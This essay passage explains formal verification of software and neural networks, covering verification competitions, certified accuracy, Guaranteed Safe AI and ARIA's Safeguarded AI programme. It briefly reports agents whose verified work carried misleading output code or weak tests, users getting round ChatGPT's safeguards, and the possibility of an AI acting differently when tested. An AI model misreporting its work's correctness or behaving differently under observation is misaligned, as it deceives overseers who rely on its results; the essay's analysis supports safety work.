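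Kleppmann compares the specification with a handwritten proof, while Livshits compares it with the program, so their positions are closer than they look and both can be right. The main specification of seL4 had about 4,900 lines, fewer than the program and far fewer than the proof. But seL4 is the kind of well-defined core that Livshits would verify. An online shop has no comparable description to start from, and the results from SWE-bench suggest that language models can't yet be relied on to write one. Calling the risk "manageable", as Kleppmann does, therefore seems too optimistic for now, at least where no person checks the specification.

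Keles agrees with Kleppmann that verification has become mainstream, but objects to the term "formally verified software" because it suggests that the whole program is right. Keles wants developers to state instead which properties they proved about which program. When verification took years, a research group's reputation depended on proving something worthwhile, and other experts reviewed the work. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of software tenfold and the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold. Reviewers clearly can't read a thousand times as many specifications.

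A dispute from February 2026 supports Keles. Symbolic Software (2026) examined Cryspen's implementation of ML-KEM, a standard way for two computers to agree on a secret key. Cryspen is known for verified cryptography, and a status file listed one component as verified. But the component's formal specification computed a different function from the official standard, and the build settings made the verifier accept the correctness proof without checking it. The mistake dated from the first version of the specification, in August 2024. Completing the proof would not have helped users, because it would have shown that the program matched the wrong function.

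Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, responded with *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). It stresses precision about guarantees, even when simplifying them would reach more people, and announces clearer documentation of what the company verifies. The Ethereum Foundation made a similar recommendation after reviewing SP1 Hypercube, software that produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. Formal verification had established strong properties for parts of it, but reviewers found gaps beyond the known limitations.

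Agents can produce convincing evidence for faulty work. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which Claude models wrote verified programs to check the answers of solvers. One checker passed verification although the unverified code that printed its result could report the wrong verdict. In another case, the agents' tests passed without detecting three deliberately planted faults. Independent reviews and tests found these problems. A developer who lists the proved properties should therefore also say who checked the specification and how.

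Keles's proposal makes claims longer. "123 formally verified libraries" would become "239 test programs that don't crash on inputs under 64 MB, when compiled for RISC-V and run on a single thread". But a bank that uses one of these libraries on several threads can tell from the longer claim, and not from the shorter one, that the proof doesn't cover its case.

Cheaper proofs also leave part of Kleppmann's economic problem unsolved, because developers pay for a good specification while their users get most of the benefit. A company that only wants to call its software verified can prove an easy property. If it has to say which property it proved, customers can at least compare its claim with what a competitor has proved.

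## When the program is a trained neural network

Training a neural network is also an automated search for a program. A network calculates its output through layers of additions and multiplications that use numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the network gives good answers on a collection of examples. No person writes the resulting program, and people can't find a loop invariant by reading its weights.

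An ordinary correctness proof can show that the code performs the network's additions and multiplications correctly, but not that the network recognises a stop sign. Proving anything about the network's answers requires a specification for them and a method that can handle the weights.

### The same label nearby

The most common specification is *local robustness*, which requires that small changes to an input leave the network's answer the same. For a given image x, it says:

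```
precondition:   each pixel value of x' is within ε of the same value in x
postcondition:  label(x') = label(x)
```

Even a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value can rise by one step, fall by one step or stay the same, the number of possible images has 1,466 digits, so a verifier has to analyse the images as a set rather than one at a time.

The simplest way to do this is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. For example, a network might have two inputs, p and q, and two neurons in each layer. ReLU is a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with 0.

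```
layer 1:  u = ReLU(p + q)    v = ReLU(p − q)
layer 2:  s = ReLU(u + v)    t = ReLU(u − v)
score:    s − t
label:    "left" if the score is 0 or more, otherwise "right"
```

Suppose p = 5, q = 2 and ε = 1, so p lies between 4 and 6 and q between 1 and 3. The lowest possible sum is the sum of the two lower bounds. The lowest possible difference is the first lower bound minus the second upper bound. The upper limits work the same way in reverse:

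| Quantity | Interval arithmetic | True range |
|---|---|---|
| u | 5 to 9 | 5 to 9 |
| v | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| s | 6 to 14 | 8 to 12 |
| t | 0 to 8 | 2 to 6 |
| score | −2 to 14 | 2 to 10 |

The label is "left" for every allowed input, but interval arithmetic can't prove it because its range for the score includes negative numbers. The error starts in layer 2. For s to be 6, u must be 5 and v must be 1, but u is 5 only when q is 1, and v is 1 only when q is 3. Interval arithmetic misses this because it ignores that u and v depend on the same q.

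With ε = 0.5, the interval for the score is 2 to 10 and the proof succeeds. If the network had two more layers of the same kind, the interval would be −4 to 28 and the proof would fail again, although the true range would be only 8 to 16. Each layer's bounds are computed from the loose bounds of the layer before, so the bounds tend to get looser as networks get deeper.

There are two main remedies. One is to split the inputs into smaller ranges. For ε = 1, halving the ranges of p and q gives four cases, with lowest possible scores of 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the label is always "left". The other remedy is to express each bound as a formula in the inputs. Here s = 2p and t = 2q, so the score is 2p − 2q, which is at least 2. This becomes harder when a ReLU's input can be either negative or positive, because no single straight-line formula fits both cases. A verifier can then approximate the ReLU or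 treat the two cases separately, but separate treatment can double the number of cases with every such neuron.

### What current verifiers can handle

The best tools combine these remedies, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The 13 competing tools had to prove properties of networks or find counterexamples within a time limit. The tasks included these:

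| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| filter for questions to a chatbot | 4,000 | every point in a given region gets the same class |
| aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | ten rules about the advice |
| small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | same label nearby |
| database and video-streaming components | 33,000 to 37 million | limited errors; a larger input gives a larger output |
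| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | same label after changes to one pixel, several or all of them |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. In second place, vibecheck settled 3,108. Its developers created it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. A deliberately simple tool settled 1,551, so many of the tasks were easy.

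Verifiers make mistakes too. Eight tools gave at least one incorrect answer, even though the penalty was 15 times the reward for a correct one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false claim that a property holds usually goes undetected unless another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox reported 204 properties as true based on samples, without proving them, and the competition recorded only two incorrect results for it. The scores therefore don't distinguish proofs from good guesses. The organisers hope eventually to require certificates for claims that a property holds, like those some SMT solvers supply.

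Some competition tasks test verifiers with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Rounding causes another problem, because many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while real networks round their numbers. An input very close to the boundary between two labels can get a different label on another machine.

### Why a robust answer can be wrong

Local robustness doesn't require the label to be right. A network that labels every image "cat" is robust for every image and every ε, just as a program that always returns an empty list meets a weak specification of sorting. The vision transformers in the competition classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. If a verifier proves that one of these networks is robust around an image the network misclassifies, the proof shows that the network gives every nearby image the same wrong label.

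Researchers therefore also measure *certified accuracy*, the share of test images for which the label is right and a verifier can prove that it stays the same nearby. Ladner and colleagues give these figures for networks trained to be robust:

| Images and ε | Correct label | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% |

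Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so 2/255 allows a change of two steps. Of the two CIFAR-10 networks, the one trained for the larger ε was much less accurate. A larger network trained for 2/255 was more accurate, at 85.37%, but its certified accuracy was only 60.28%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the images for this network, so the true share of correct and robust answers could be higher.

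Measuring certified accuracy requires a person to label each test image, and each proof covers only a small region around one image. A car's camera will take pictures that lie outside all of these regions.

Choosing ε is difficult too. If it is too large, the specification requires the same label for images that show different things, but a small ε excludes changes that people would barely notice, such as a slight turn of the camera, which can change many pixels a great deal. One set of competition tasks covers camera movement directly, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a second neural network to generate distorted images, and the verifier proves that the classifier labels all of them correctly. Any unrealistic distortions the second network generates become part of the specification.

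Nobody has a formula that determines from the pixels whether an image shows a pedestrian. It would have to include someone in a wheelchair and someone half hidden behind a van, but exclude a life-size poster of a person. With such a formula, people could find pedestrians without training a network. For many tasks, people use a neural network because they don't have a specification.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

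Some networks have tasks that are already mathematical. ACAS Xu is a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The version in the competition consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. The five inputs describe the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft, so there is no need to define what an aircraft looks like. The five outputs are scores for different pieces of advice, and the lowest score wins. One of the ten properties says, roughly:

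```
precondition:   the other aircraft is close, almost straight ahead
                and flying towards this one, and both are fast
postcondition:  the advice is not "clear of conflict"
```

This property covers whole ranges of distances and speeds, not just inputs close to a few examples, and a pilot can judge whether it makes sense. When researchers first verified these networks, individual proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows just under two minutes per proof.

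The ten properties still leave gaps. The property above would allow advice to turn left when turning right is safer. It also doesn't cover whether the aircraft will miss each other, which depends on how they respond to the advice.

To prove something about the outcome, one has to add equations for how the system moves. The competition includes nine control tasks of this kind, each with two to six numbers describing the system's state. A *safety certificate*, itself a neural network here, marks out a region of states, and the verifier checks two conditions:

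```
every state in the region is safe
from every state in the region, the next state is also in the region
```

The region works like a loop invariant. A system that starts inside the region stays inside and is always safe, as long as the equations describe its movement correctly.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed applying proofs of this kind to the most powerful AI systems, which would run only if they provably met safety requirements. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a general framework with three components:

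```
world model:           the possible outcomes of each action
safety specification:  which outcomes are acceptable
verifier:              proves that every possible outcome of every action
                       the AI system may take is acceptable
```

When such a proof is impossible, the verifier could instead prove an upper limit on the probability of an unacceptable outcome.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can't provide enough assurance for very capable systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

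It is difficult to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because somebody has to define harm, and people disagree about borderline cases. Whether advice causes harm also depends on many facts about the world and the person who follows it. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. People already routinely write specifications by hand for narrower tasks, such as keeping a robot from colliding with anything.

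Critics object that neither the world model nor the specification can be accurate enough in the cases that matter most. Suppose a DNA synthesis machine must never produce a dangerous virus. Verifying this directly would require predicting what any DNA sequence might do in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation of a living cell covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, likens such demands to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

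Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most δ at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − δ)^n. A system that acts once a second for a day takes 86,400 steps. If δ is one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability is only about 0.02%. To guarantee 99.99%, δ has to be about one in a billion, and people would need evidence that the model is wrong that rarely.

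A model can also allow for everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do. A driving system could assume that a pedestrian may walk in any direction at up to a certain speed. The proof would then not need a theory of human behavior, but the car might have to drive very slowly past every busy pavement.

They also reply that an AI system can only carry out complicated dangerous plans if the world is predictable enough, in which case an accurate world model should be possible too. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a verifier has to cover every plan the system might choose, while the system needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way.

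Their strongest reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that people can examine them. That is a good reason to build such models, but the assumptions may still be false, so calling the result "guaranteed" is misleading unless they are stated with it.

### Verifying something smaller

The framework allows the verifier to check an AI system's output instead of the system itself. AI-written programs with proofs already work this way, since a trusted checker decides whether to accept what an untrusted search proposes. DNA synthesis could also be restricted by a simpler rule, such as allowing only sequences on an approved list. That rule is easy to verify, but it excludes useful new sequences, and experts still have to decide what belongs on the list.

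For a machine that moves, one can verify a small controller that overrides the network when necessary:

```
if the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance plus a margin
then brake
else do what the network recommends
```

The margin has to cover everything the car could do before the next check. The proof then has to model the monitor, the brakes and the car's motion, but not how the network chooses its recommendations. At 20 metres per second, a car that slows by 8 metres per second every second needs 25 metres to stop. On ice it might slow by only 2 metres per second every second and need 100 metres, so a proof that assumes dry roads wouldn't apply. If a neural network has to detect the obstacle, the problem of defining a pedestrian also returns. The method works best when simple sensors can measure everything the monitor needs.

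A small network can also act as a filter for a larger one. EU law requires chatbots to answer truthfully when users ask whether they are talking to a robot, and one network in the competition recognises this question. A language model turns each question into 30 numbers, the coordinates of a point. The researchers generated variations of each question and drew a box around the resulting points, and the verifier tries to prove that the filter recognises every point in the box. The proof doesn't cover wordings outside the box. It also doesn't cover the larger model's answer, so the chatbot could still answer falsely after the filter recognises the question.

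Sometimes people can replace the network with ordinary code. *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, describes software that analysed a network trained to add numbers and produced Python code for the method it had learned. The researchers then used Dafny to prove that the method adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. Addition has an exact specification, but the same approach would not supply one for a network that recognises pedestrians.

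These methods avoid having to understand a large network, but they all need a task with a small, precise requirement. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software for this reason, but argues that this approach can't replace work on the safety of general-purpose AI. Developers who restricted their AI to verified outputs would also have trouble competing, because it would be less useful than unrestricted systems.

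### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would let powerful AI control things like energy networks only with a mathematical safety guarantee. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine teams would develop such guarantees for safety-critical uses (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

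The programme has since changed direction twice. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explained why the agency had cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. General-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities. ARIA redirected the money to tools that those models could use.

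ARIA then dropped the planned second phase for physical systems and moved its focus to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had hoped to show that access through a gatekeeper would be much safer than a general-purpose chat service. But this would greatly reduce the risks only if the most dangerous models were not openly available, since people could otherwise bypass the gatekeeper, and ARIA concluded that this assumption had failed. Programme director Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

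By early December 2026, the programme had produced more groundwork than finished systems:

- ARIA had funded 22 theory projects to define a common language for world models, specifications and proofs. Their intended result is a single document about as long as a dissertation.
- A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains had interviewed more than 80 specialists, built a library and mathematical models of supply processes, and begun working with companies on applications.
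- ARIA had chosen eight cybersecurity projects, with £22 million between them, to test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. Their targets include code on Android devices and software that contains AI agents.

The programme's public pages describe no AI system in everyday use that has the kind of safety guarantee the programme set out to demonstrate. The cybersecurity projects are also very new. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a funding call that offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team and had a deadline of 31 October 2026.

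Physical systems remain a later goal in the revised plan. Ammann describes a main controller with a monitor and a backup controller, and a proof that the three are safe together. The plan also proposes training networks to find safety certificates, which a small trusted program would then check. For now, most of the new money goes to proving ordinary software and hardware secure, where the specifications are easier to write than for a power grid or a chatbot.
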